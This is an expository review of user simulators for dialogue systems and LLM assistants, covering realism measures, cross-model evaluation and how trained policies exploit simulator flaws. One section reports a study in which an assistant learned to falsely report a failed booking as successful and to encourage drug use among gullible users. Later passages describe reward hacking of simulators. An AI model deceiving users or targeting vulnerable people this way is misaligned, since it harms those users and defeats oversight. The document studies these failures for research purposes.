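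Simulated callers booked their flights more often than real ones but took longer on average to do it. Schatzmann and colleagues suggest that real callers hang up when a call is going slowly, which would lower their success rate and keep long calls out of their average completion time. They also suggest that a small group of experts may finish quickly while a larger group of novices gets stuck in long calls and fails, a division that is lost when a simulator pools all callers. They didn't test either explanation, and the substitute dialogue manager may have added some of the extra turns.

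Pietquin's model did worse than Levin's on goal completion, even though only Pietquin's took the caller's goal into account. The model kept that goal fixed during a call and made the simulated caller less likely to mention anything outside it, whereas real callers change their goals and bring up other things.

Levin's and Pietquin's models therefore simulated the average caller well. They were worse at simulating unusual callers, who lose patience or ask for something unexpected, and a developer who looked only at averages would have missed most of these faults. Schatzmann and colleagues warn that simulated dialogues may be unrealistic even if all their measured properties are identical to those of the training data, and that nobody can specify how close the match needs to be.

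### Predicting the system's score

Williams (2007), in *A Method for Evaluating and Comparing User Simulations*, proposed judging a simulated user by how well it predicts a given system's performance with a given population of users, instead of measuring its realism directly. By this standard, a simulated user can get many details of behaviour wrong as long as it predicts the system's performance accurately.

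Williams tested the idea on a voice dialler at AT&T's research laboratory. The dialler could connect callers to any of about 30,000 people. The designer first assigns a score to each call. The dialler earned 20 points for reaching the right person and lost 20 for reaching the wrong person or hanging up. It also lost 5 if the caller hung up after the first turn, and 1 for every turn. In one call, the system misheard a name, asked again and connected the caller after six turns, for a score of 14.

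The method compares the whole distribution of scores, so it can detect a simulator that gets the average right by producing only middling calls. For any score x, let F₀(x) be the share of real calls that scored lower, counting ties as half, and let F₁(x) be the same share for simulated calls. The normalised Cramér-von Mises divergence is

D = α √( Σ (F₀(xᵢ) − F₁(xᵢ))² ), with α = √( 12N₀ / (4N₀² − 1) ),

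where the sum runs over the scores of the N₀ real calls. The factor α puts the result between 0, for identical distributions, and 1, for distributions that don't overlap at all. For a reasonably large number of calls, D is about 1.7 times the typical gap between the two curves.

Williams used 468 calls from 40 people who had a real reason to phone someone, and avoided paid subjects because they role-play and face no consequences when the system fails. Of the two simulated callers, one was always patient and cooperative, and the other behaved in different ways as often as the real callers did in 320 of the calls. When the system asked for a name, for example, this second caller hung up 8.9% of the time and said something outside the system's vocabulary 14.7% of the time. Each simulated caller made 1,000 calls with perfect speech recognition and another 1,000 with errors like those in the recordings.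 Williams compared the scores of these simulated calls with those of the other 148 real calls, which came from different people than the 320 did.

| Source of the calls | Speech recognition | Divergence from the 148 test calls |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | No errors | 0.36 |
| Fitted to recorded calls | No errors | 0.21 |
| Always cooperative | Simulated errors | 0.20 |
| Fitted to recorded calls | Simulated errors | 0.067 |
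| The 320 real training calls | Real | 0.098 |

Adding realistic mishearings to an unrealistically patient simulated caller helped as much as making the caller realistic without adding mishearings. The best simulator came slightly closer to the test calls than the other group of real callers did, but the difference is well within sampling error. Williams knew in advance which simulators should be best and worst, so the experiment shows that the measure can rank crude simulators in the expected order, which is easier than telling two good ones apart.

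To estimate how many real calls a finer comparison needs, Williams generated artificial score distributions and checked how often the measure ranked them correctly. With 50 real calls, the divergences of two simulators have to differ by at least 0.12 for 95% confidence in their order, while with 1,000 calls a difference of 0.04 is enough.

Even with 1,000 calls, the divergence is unlikely to reveal that a simulator misses a rare failure. Suppose one real call in a hundred gets the worst possible score, and a simulator reproduces everything except those calls. Its divergence would be only about 0.01, too small to distinguish it from a perfect simulator.

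Williams lists other limits. Very different conversations can produce the same scores, so the measure's usefulness depends on whether the designer's scoring includes what matters. The measure doesn't show how to improve a bad simulator. It also requires real calls to the system under test, but developers most want a simulator for a system that nobody has used yet. Williams expects that a simulator that predicts one system's scores well will probably do the same for another, but the experiment covered only one system.

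Researchers still judge simulators by their predictions. Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, formally define separate objectives for training and evaluation. For training, the simulator should behave as much like real users as possible. Ai's random student fits this training objective poorly, since its unrealistic answers led to better teaching strategies.

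In 2012, Pietquin and Hastie compared 13 kinds of measure against eight features that a good one should have, such as predicting a system's performance with real users and not penalising plausible new behaviour. None had all eight. The Cramér-von Mises divergence and SUPER, a score from work by Rieser and Lemon, were among the best. SUPER is partly a test of coverage, because it subtracts a point whenever real users sometimes perform an action in a given context and the simulated user never does. But it also adds a point when the real and simulated frequencies of an action are close enough, so if real users perform an action only 1% of the time, the added point can cancel the deduction. SUPER also can't detect a missing action that nobody has defined or that doesn't occur in the recordings. Pietquin and Hastie also included measures based on the policies trained with a simulator. This line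 of work led to cross-model evaluation, in which developers test a policy on a simulated user it wasn't trained on.

### Asking people to judge

Another test is to show people a transcript and ask whether the user was human. Ai and Litman (2008), in *Assessing Dialog System User Simulation Evaluation Measures Using Human Judges*, tried this with a computer tutor for physics. They gave 12 transcripts each to 30 college students who had taken a course on Newtonian physics. Of the 180 transcripts, 45 came from real students and 45 from each of three simulators. The "random" simulator picked any recorded student answer, regardless of the question. The "correctness" simulator answered each question correctly as often as real students did, and the "cluster" simulator was also more likely to be correct if it had correctly answered the last question on the same topic.

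Two judges read each transcript and were asked whether the student was a person or a computer. Their agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.022 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They were right 39% of the time if "can't tell" counts as wrong, and about 55% of the time when they gave a definite answer. Answering "computer" every time would have been right 75% of the time.

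| Source of the transcript | Judged human (%) | Can't tell (%) | Judged computer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | 48.9 | 28.9 | 22.2 |
| Cluster | 43.3 | 31.1 | 25.6 |
| Correctness | 41.1 | 26.7 | 32.2 |
| Random | 20.0 | 28.9 | 51.1 |

Taken together, though, the answers ranked the four sources in the order that Ai and Litman had predicted. Only the random simulator differed significantly from the real students. The judges couldn't reliably tell the other two simulators from real students, but with 45 transcripts from each source, that doesn't show that those simulators were as good.

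Many student turns were one or two words long, and all three simulators reused real students' answers, so the wording was human in every transcript. The judges therefore had little evidence except whether the answers fitted the questions and one another. Some judges also relied on doubtful rules: 16% thought people would give longer answers, and 9% thought only a person would admit to not knowing something.

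Ai and Litman then tested whether six simple automatic measures, including the number of turns, the words per turn and the share of correct answers, could replace the judges. The measures explained only 12% of the variation in ratings on the human-or-computer question. A model trained only to rank transcripts did better. It put 18% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 50% for guessing, and its average scores ranked the four sources as the judges had. These measures can therefore help to rank simulators, at least for this tutor, but they are a poor guide to whether any one conversation looks real.

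Tutoring researchers later replaced these simulators with prompted language models, often without measuring how good the simulations were. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) compared such models with real students in maths tutoring and found that the models did poorly on both automatic measures and human evaluation.

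## How trained systems exploit a simulated user

Tests of how closely simulated users resemble real ones use conversations that people had with an existing system. Training then produces a new system by selecting behaviour that scores well with the simulator. A simulated user can therefore look accurate before training but be a very poor guide to how real users would behave with the trained system.

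A line of algebra shows why. Let J(π, S) be the average reward that a dialogue policy π earns with simulated users, and J(π, H) the average it would earn with people. Then

J(π, S) = J(π, H) + [J(π, S) − J(π, H)].

The first term on the right is how well the policy serves people, and the bracket is the simulator gap for that policy. Reinforcement learning raises only their sum, the left-hand side, so a point gained from the simulator's errors counts as much as a point gained by serving callers better. If policy A scores 12 points with either kind of caller, while policy B scores 15 with simulated callers and 6 with people, training will settle on B.

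Training keeps whatever raises the score, so a policy can exploit a simulated user without detecting that the caller is a program. Such detection is a separate problem in safety tests. A long search makes the exploitation worse. A simulator may be accurate on average across thousands of possible policies and still overrate the highest-scoring one, because being overrated is one way to get the highest score.

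### Three simulators and three policies

In the early 2000s, researchers usually tested a learned policy on the same simulated user that had trained it. In 2005, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues showed how misleading this can be in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*. They fitted the bigram, Levin and Pietquin simulators to the same 697 recorded travel calls, trained one policy with each, and then tested every policy on all three, a method called cross-model evaluation.

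The system had to fill and confirm four slots for a one-way flight, which gave 81 dialogue states. In each turn, for each of the four slots, it could ask for the value, confirm it explicitly, confirm it implicitly or do nothing. Including hanging up, it had 256 actions. A few rules blocked pointless actions, such as confirming a city that the caller hadn't named. Each policy learned from 100,000 simulated calls, in which the system earned 20 points for a completed booking and lost 1 for every action.

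For the tests, the researchers used a finer score that gave 25 points for each slot filled and another 25 for each slot confirmed, and again subtracted 1 per action. A perfect call scores just under 200. With its own simulator, even the bigram policy averaged 129.9, while the best of the four systems that experts had designed by hand averaged 108.2 in the recordings. The comparison was unfair because the hand-designed systems earned their scores with real callers, but a paper that reported only these results could have claimed a 20% improvement.

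The bigram policy's score fell to 62.9 on the Pietquin simulator, but the policies trained with the Levin and Pietquin simulators did about as well on the bigram simulator as the bigram policy did.

Schatzmann and colleagues traced the collapse to the many states in which the bigram policy only confirmed something implicitly, as in "You're flying to New York", without asking a question. In the recordings, such a confirmation usually came with a question, so callers usually replied. The bigram table recorded that replies followed confirmations but not that the question prompted them, so its simulated callers replied even when there was no question. Pietquin's simulated callers mostly stayed silent, especially if the city was right. The policy then kept repeating itself and lost a point each turn.

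### Asking for everything at once

Another habit persisted in the cross-model test. All three policies opened the call by asking for all four slots at once. On average, they asked for more than 90% of the unknown slots in each state, whereas the four hand-designed systems asked for 24% to 43%.

Asking for everything at once is attractive because it can earn a higher reward. If the caller answers every question and the recogniser makes no mistakes, a system that does this needs three actions: one to ask, one to confirm all four answers and one to end the call. It earns 20 − 3 = 17 points. A system that asks for and confirms one slot at a time needs nine actions and earns 11.

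Now suppose that a share p of real callers hang up when they hear a four-part question, which leaves the system with −1 point, and that nobody hangs up on short questions. The first system then averages

17(1 − p) − p = 17 − 18p,

which is below 11 once p exceeds one third. Long answers also give the recogniser more chances to go wrong, so the true break-even point is lower. None of the three simulators made callers less cooperative, or misunderstandings more common, as the number of questions grew. Within the simulation, the four-part question was simply the best opening.

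A 2006 survey by Schatzmann and colleagues includes a conversation of this kind. In a single turn, the system asks for the caller's origin, destination, travel date, travel time, airline, and preference for a window or aisle seat. The simulated caller answers all six questions in order.

Cross-model evaluation can only reveal a fault that the simulators don't share. For example, it showed that the bigram policy failed with callers who behaved differently from those it was trained with. No caller in any of the three simulators objected to a barrage of questions, so policies that asked questions this way scored well in all three. The problem was noticed only when a person looked at what the policies did.

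Schatzmann and colleagues also looked for a way to test the learned policies without a simulator. They measured how closely the system's behaviour in 643 of the recorded calls resembled each policy, and found that the more similar calls had gone slightly better. The correlation was 0.28 for the Pietquin policy, 0.21 for the Levin policy and 0.16 for the bigram policy, which is the order one would hope for. But even 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in scores. None of the recorded systems asked for everything at once, so the recordings contain little evidence about that habit, which most needed testing.

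### Policies that worked with people

Training on simulated users can still work. The group at Cambridge kept improving its agenda-based simulator and its model of recognition errors, and the policies it trained this way worked on the telephone. In 2011, Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues tested one with paid callers who had to find a pub or restaurant in Cambridge (*On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*). The callers rated 85.7% of 466 calls as successful, compared with 36.3% for a system that chose its actions at random.

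In the same paper, Gašić and colleagues trained a policy on calls with people instead of a simulator. Earlier methods needed about 100,000 calls because they learned the value of each action in each state more or less separately. The researchers used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes similar situations have similar values, so each call also provides information about situations close to those that occurred in it. The method also estimates its own uncertainty, so the system can try actions that might be good and avoid those already known to be bad. After 680 calls, the policy's success rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of the policy trained in simulation.

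The simulated callers had in effect worked about as well as real ones. Gašić and colleagues point out that the simulator had taken several person-years to build, and suggest that it may simply have matched real callers closely.

Two years later, Gašić, Breslin and colleagues got a different result in *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*. They gave the system a description of the dialogue with 129 features instead of four, and compared three policies in conversations with paid callers.

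| How the policy was trained | Test calls with people | Successful calls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated calls | 400 | 93.5 |
| 100,000 simulated calls | 397 | 91.2 |
| About 1,000 calls with people | 410 | 96.8 |

Training on 1,000 real calls gave better results than training on 10,000 simulated ones, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Adding another 90,000 simulated calls did not help and may have done harm, which the researchers tentatively attribute to over-fitting on the simulator. The drop from 93.5% to 91.2% is small enough to be chance, but it is also what the algebra predicts when a policy can no longer find ways to serve callers better and keeps raising its score through the bracketed term.

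Learning from people removes the errors in the simulated caller's behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that the reward is right. In the 2011 experiment, callers pressed 1 at the end of a call if they thought they had got what they needed. Among calls that had in fact left something out, they pressed 1 after 26% with the random system and 68% with the policy trained in simulation. The trained policy's sensible behaviour made its failures harder to notice. As training on these ratings continued past about 1,500 calls, the ratings and the actual completion rate diverged, and performance fluctuated instead of settling. For the 2013 experiment, Gašić and colleagues kept a call for training only if the caller's verdict agreed with an automatic check against the assigned task. That left 1,081 of 1,274 calls, and learning was stable.

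### Realism against variety

Training can exploit whatever is unrealistic in a simulated user, but making the user more realistic does not always produce a better system. The standard example is a physics tutor study, *Comparing User Simulation Models For Dialog Strategy Learning* (Ai, Tetreault and Litman, 2007), in which a random simulated student led to better teaching strategies than more lifelike ones did. How far this result generalizes depends on the details of the experiment.

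The policy chose only how the tutor responded to each answer, either stating clearly whether the student was right or being vague. The aim was to make students sound more certain. The realistic simulated student gave answers that were certain or uncertain and correct or incorrect as often as real students had in the same situation. The restricted random student gave each of these four kinds of answer with equal probability. A third picked any recorded answer, regardless of the question. Each simulated student produced 40,000 training dialogues. Ai and colleagues then tested all the policies on the realistic student and counted how many of 500 dialogues had more certainty than the median dialogue in the training data.

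In the simplest set-up, the policy trained on the restricted random student reached 390, the one trained on the realistic student 222 and the one trained on the fully random student 192. The realistic student's policy therefore did worse than the restricted random student's even when tested on the realistic student. The recordings came from only 26 students, and about a quarter of the possible dialogue states never occurred in them. The realistic student rarely entered those states, so the policy trained on it never learned what to do there. The fully random student had the opposite problem, because it got 90% of questions wrong and spent its time deep in the tutor's remedial explanations.

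The restricted random student kept its advantage on this measure in all four set-ups, but on average certainty it did clearly better in only one. More importantly, every test used a simulated student. The experiment is evidence that variety helps when recordings are scarce, but it doesn't show that real students would have learned or felt anything different. Ai later found that realism helps in testing, where a simulated user built from the statistics of real behaviour gave results similar to those from human users.

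In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) built six simulated users for a restaurant-booking system. Three took their next step from an agenda, and three had learned it from recorded conversations. Each worded its turns using fixed templates, sentences retrieved from real conversations or sentences generated by a neural network. The researchers trained one system with each simulated user and tested every system against all six. They also had 100 paid participants try each system and report whether it had solved their problem.

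| Simulated user in training | Success with that simulated user (%) | Average success over all six (%) | Problem solved, according to people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, retrieved sentences | 92.5 | 93.5 | 90.6 |
| Agenda, generated sentences | 98.0 | 88.2 | 90.4 |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 96.5 | 57.3 | 82.3 |
| Agenda, templates | 98.3 | 82.0 | 81.4 |
| Learned, templates | 97.8 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
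| Learned, generated in one step | 79.8 | 46.1 | 60.7 |

A system's score on its own simulated user (the first column of figures) barely predicts its rating from people (the last column), with a rank correlation of 0.14. The system with the best score on its own simulated user ranked fourth with people, and the one people rated highest had the second-lowest score. When each system's score is averaged over all six simulated users, the correlation with people's ratings is 0.83. Six systems are a small sample, and people's ratings of the middle ones are too close to separate them, but the difference between the two correlations is what one would expect if own-simulator scores mostly reflect fit to the simulator.

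The simulated users differed in how much real user behavior they covered, which explains part of the pattern. Real users sometimes turned down a suggestion and asked whether there was anything else. The agenda-based users had an explicit rule for this, but the learned users rarely did it, so systems trained with the learned users had little training in responding to it. Those systems succeeded in only about 20% to 35% of conversations with agenda-based users.

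Variety of wording seems to have helped too. The simulated user that trained the best system took its sentences from real conversations and had a vocabulary of 383 words, about twice that of the one with templates. Yet volunteers who rated the six simulated users from sample dialogues put it fourth. They rated the learned user with templates highest, though the system it trained came fifth when people used it. Someone reading single transcripts notices a clumsy sentence more easily than the absence of a kind of request.

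### When the simulated user also gives the score

In most of the telephone experiments, the designer's formula set the reward and the simulated caller only supplied the conversation. A language model can both play the user and rate the assistant, so the assistant can learn to exploit the ratings as well as the simulated user's behavior.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an assistant would learn to exploit simulated users. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small assistant that already had safety training, in rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one of the four situations, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant admitted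 that something had gone wrong. Within a few rounds, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to question whether the trip was a good idea.

In that experiment, every simulated user could be fooled in the same way. The researchers then looked at therapy-like conversations in which only some users rewarded bad advice. The background text for these users implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and they gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. The other users were independent and preferred sound advice. When only 2% of users were gullible, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and continued to give the others appropriate advice. This policy gets more positive feedback than treating everyone alike, because both groups approve of the advice they get. The effect persisted when the background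 texts differed in other ways, so it didn't depend on the word "gullible" or anything like it.

This assistant scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to stop the behaviour, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some situations. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but it began talking users out of the trip instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

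The simulated users were exploitable by design, and no real person took part. Williams and colleagues concede that the feedback isn't representative of users in general and argue that it only has to be plausible for a small minority. That argument is reasonable for the 2% experiment but weaker for the others. The work does establish that an assistant can learn through training to find such a minority without anyone directing it to. Making simulated users realistic on average would not prevent this, since an assistant trained with a simulator that got 98% of users exactly right would still have learned to harm the remaining 2%.

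The models in that study are old, but later researchers have found similar behaviour without trying to produce it. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes "user-simulator hacking" in the training of agents that carry out tasks for a simulated user. The researchers trained one agent with a simulated user at a low temperature, which makes a language model's wording vary little from run to run, and another with the same model at a high temperature. The first agent earned higher rewards and reached them sooner, but its ability to do the tasks got worse as it adapted to that one user's habits. Greater variety in the simulated user reduced the problem.

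A simulated user trained with a reward can also learn to exploit that reward. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a small language model scored how well another model imitated a person in conversation. The imitator learned to write very long replies, repeat what had just been said, and put several alternative answers in brackets. When the researchers added filters for the simpler tricks and a reward for suitable length, it learned new ones. A much stronger model that was not used in training gave lower scores than the small model did to replies that used any of these tricks.

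### The 2026 trial with assistants

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, published in May 2026, is the nearest modern equivalent of the 2005 experiment, and it adds a trial with people, which that experiment lacked. Suh, Raj and colleagues trained several copies of the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and changed only the simulated user. The simplest simulated user was a larger model instructed to act as a user. Another was the same model after further training on the user's side of real ChatGPT conversations, following the UserLM recipe. Each conversation lasted up to five exchanges, and two other language models then scored it from 0 to 10. The scoring models were given the user's goal, but the assistant was not.

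The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of fiction with an assistant's help. At each turn, participants saw replies from two assistants side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose one. The conversation continued from the reply they chose, for at least five turns.

The first three columns of figures below show the judges' scores out of 100. The second simulated user was fine-tuned on later conversations with other assistants, and no assistant trained with it.

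| Assistant | With the role-playing user | With the fine-tuned user | With the second fine-tuned user | Chosen by people over the starting assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 50.6 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 | 58.1 |

Training against the role-playing model raised the assistant's score with that model by 20 points, but people showed no clear preference for it over the starting assistant, choosing it 50.6% of the time (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%). People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the starting assistant, and they chose it over the other trained assistant 57.3% of the time. As in 2005, the policy trained with the better simulator did well in all the tests, while the policy trained with the worse one did well mainly with the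 simulator used to train it.

In the second row, the assistant trained with the role-playing user gained 12 points even with simulated users not used in its training, but people still didn't prefer it. Cross-model evaluation ranked the assistants correctly but greatly overstated the weaker one's gain. Part of that gain may have come from pleasing the judges, since changing the simulated user doesn't correct a flaw in the scoring. Participants' comments fit this explanation. They liked the assistant's thoroughness and surface polish but often found it stiff and full of bullet points.

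Suh and colleagues also tried to improve the role-playing user. They tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult tasks from real conversations, with three judge models checking each reply against a list of requirements. The assistant met 51.1% of the requirements before this training and 53.6% after training with the plain role-playing user. The score was 56.6% when each simulated conversation started with a real user's first message, and 57.7% when the role-player had a persona, such as an impatient user. Training with the fine-tuned user raised it to 61.5%. Using a larger model as the role-player brought no significant improvement, but using a larger fine-tuned user did, and the largest raised the score to 64.8%. This is probably because a more capable model writes more fluently as a user without behaving any more like one, whereas fine-tuning uses the extra capacity to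 copy real users more closely.

The results cover only part of what developers do with simulated users, because the assistants were small and the trial with people involved only writing tasks. On WildBench, the choice of simulated user mattered most for creative writing and role play. It made no significant difference for maths or coding, where success depends more on getting the answer right. Prompted users can still be useful for training. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, from October 2026, every assistant trained with simulated users improved on the starting model, whether the user was prompted or learned. But that improvement was measured on a benchmark, and the role-playing user in the May study also produced a small benchmark gain that disappeared in tests with people.

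### Choosing a system by its simulated score

A developer who never trains a system on a simulated user can still fit the system to one. Suppose a team writes 20 versions of an assistant's instructions, tests each on the same simulated customer and releases the version with the highest success rate. Suppose also that all 20 work equally well with real people, but the simulator's quirks give their scores a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the released version will look about 5.6 points better than a typical one, even though it is no better for real customers. Running more simulated conversations doesn't fix this, because it reduces sampling error but leaves the effect of the quirks in place.

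Picking the best of 20 candidates is a much weaker search than 100,000 rounds of reinforcement learning, so it exploits the simulator more slowly. But the search grows with each release if a team keeps using the same simulated users to tune its prompts and safety training and to choose its model.

In the restaurant experiment, four of the six systems had success rates between 98.5% and 99% when tested with the learned user with templates, and the system trained with that simulated user ranked narrowly first. People judged that the same four systems had solved their problem between 78% and 91% of the time, and that system ranked last of the four. Shi and colleagues recommend testing with several different simulated users when a trial with people is too expensive.

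It also helps to keep one simulated user out of all tuning and use it only for a final check, as machine-learning researchers do with test data. The check becomes less useful each time developers change the system in response to a score they dislike. It also works only if this simulated user's faults differ from those of the ones used for tuning. The three telephone simulators of 2005 had quite different designs but shared the fault that mattered most. Prompted language models may have even more in common with one another, because most of them were first built as assistants.

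## How language-model users differ from people

If prompted language models share faults because they were all built as assistants, comparing them with one another won't reveal those faults. Researchers need to compare them with people doing the same tasks. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (March 2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people and 31 language-model simulators work through the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same assistant.

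### People in the simulator's place

The tasks came from τ-bench, the airline and shop test in which a program checks the company's database to decide whether the assistant passes. The customer has an instruction that the assistant can't see, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The customer can be a person or a program, so Zhou and colleagues gave the instructions to people and kept everything else the same, including the assistant, GPT-5.2.

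These people were acting too, since they were crowd workers in the United States with no real order to return. Williams avoided this kind of participant in the voice-dialler experiment. The researchers also dropped conversations that a language model flagged because someone had played the part badly. Real customers are probably less patient and less orderly than this group, and if so, the study understates the gap.

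Three separate groups of participants covered all the tasks. For each feature of the user's turns, the researchers compared the simulator's figure M with the human figure H using the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

A Dice score is 100 when the figures for the model and for people are identical. GPT-4o used a polite word such as "please" or "thanks" in 49.0% of its turns, while people did so in 15.3% of theirs. Its Dice score for politeness is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 47.6. The table gives the same calculation for three other features.

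| Share of the user's turns that | People (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| contain a polite word | 15.3 | 49.0 | 47.6 |
| are at most three words long | 29.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| express uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 | 66.7 |
| switch to another approach or request | 8.4 | 19.1 | 61.1 |

The Dice score depends only on the ratio of the simulator's rate to the human rate. A simulator that does something twice as often as people scores 66.7, whether the rates are 2% and 1% or 80% and 40%. The score is therefore far more sensitive to rare behaviour than the Kullback-Leibler divergence is. If people ask for clarification in 0.8% of their turns and a simulator never does, the simulator scores zero on that feature.

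Zhou and colleagues averaged the Dice scores within four groups: communication style (D1), how the user gives information (D2), how the user handles uncertainty and clarification (D3), and how the user reacts to errors (D4). They then combined these averages with two other measures in the User-Sim Index:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6.

ECE, the calibration error, is the average absolute difference between the assistant's success rates with simulated users and with human users, across groups of tasks of similar difficulty. Eval measures how closely a simulator's answers to a satisfaction survey match people's answers. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 45.1, 86.6, 74.5 and 87.6 on the four behavioural groups, 88.1 on calibration and 74.3 on the survey, for an average of 76.0. People compared with other people scored 92.7.

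Simulators did worst on communication style, where none scored above 60.8, compared with 87.4 for people. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike, except to some extent within the GPT family. Claude Opus 4 had an index of 59.2, well below the 72.1 of the much weaker GPT-4o mini.

Pairs of conversations about the same task illustrate these numbers. When the assistant asked for a name and postcode to process the return of an air purifier, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, explained that it had forgotten its order number, and finished in three turns. In another task, the assistant looked up a booking that didn't match the trip, and the person repeatedly wrote "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologised, asked for help identifying the right booking, and suggested adding bags to the one already open. Zhou and colleagues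 chose these examples to illustrate the pattern, so the examples don't show how common it is. Another weakness is that the error-reaction scores come from word lists applied to every turn, whether or not the assistant had just made a mistake.

The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It completed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%, and Zhou and colleagues describe these simulators as an "easy mode". It completed fewer with all four models trained specifically to imitate users or to sound human. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. UserLM, for example, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. A simulator that is too helpful in some conversations and confused in others could therefore match the human success rate by accident.

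Those success rates come from the database check, which often disagreed with the participants. Participants judged that the assistant had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that passed. When asked for its opinion instead, GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the task was done, but it overrated how human the assistant seemed by more than half the length of the scale.

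Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the simulator's faults by changing its prompt. On 50 of the tasks, they told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Emotional turns fell from 1.3%, which matched the human rate, to 0.7%, even though the prompt asked for frustration. Overall, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

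A test of one prompt on one model can't rule out that another prompt would work, but *AutoSim* (2026) found a similar limit with several methods. Its simulated users of a search assistant wrote 37.5 words per message, against 12.8 for real users. The researchers tried an instruction to be terse, repeated automatic rewriting, and examples of real messages. After each change, a classifier given one real and one simulated session still identified the real one at least 85% of the time.

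### What simulators miss and what they invent

Two studies published in May 2026 compared whole distributions of behaviour instead of averages. Both used recorded conversations with chatbots, so the real users had their own reasons for writing.

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and gave each user's goal to 24 simulators. A language model then described how the user behaved in every real and simulated conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers. Software sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. The researchers could then compare the share of real conversations in each cluster with the share of simulated ones.

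Suppose terse orders make up 4% of real conversations and 0.1% of simulated ones, and the percentages are reversed for effusive goodbyes. If P is the real distribution and Q the simulated one, the shortage of simulated terse orders raises the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), and the excess of simulated goodbyes raises D(Q‖P). The Jensen-Shannon divergence is sensitive to both errors because it compares P and Q with their average.

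| Compared with the real users | Divergence, coding | Divergence, writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, mixed | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b, mixed | 0.251 | 0.401 |

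Every simulator differed from the real users much more than a second group of real users did. UserLM's figures probably overstate its similarity to real users, since it was trained on WildChat. The clusters seem meaningful, because people shown three descriptions, two from the same cluster, picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time.

The coding ranking looks quite different from the one on τ-bench. HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained to imitate people, nearly matched the best simulator in coding but came last of 31 on τ-bench, with an index of 46.9. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 61.7 on τ-bench. The two studies measure different things, so the change of task may not fully explain the different rankings, but a simulator's realism score in one setting doesn't reliably predict its realism in another.

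Mehri and colleagues also looked at which behaviours fell into each category when Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated users in coding. It captured much of the practical work of solving a problem, such as asking for alternatives, rejecting a proposed solution and pointing out errors, but it was too pleasant. It missed terse messages, businesslike exchanges and blunt orders, and it invented enthusiasm, gratitude, greetings and farewells.

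Mixing two simulators, by picking one at random for each conversation, helped a little. The best mixture for coding lowered the divergence from 0.246 to 0.226. Mixing Claude Haiku 4.5 with the open model gemma-4-31B-it gave a worse coding result than gemma-4-31B-it alone. Mixing works when each simulator produces behaviour that the other lacks, but most of the 24 simulators behaved similarly. A mixture also can't produce behaviour that neither simulator produces, such as giving blunt orders.

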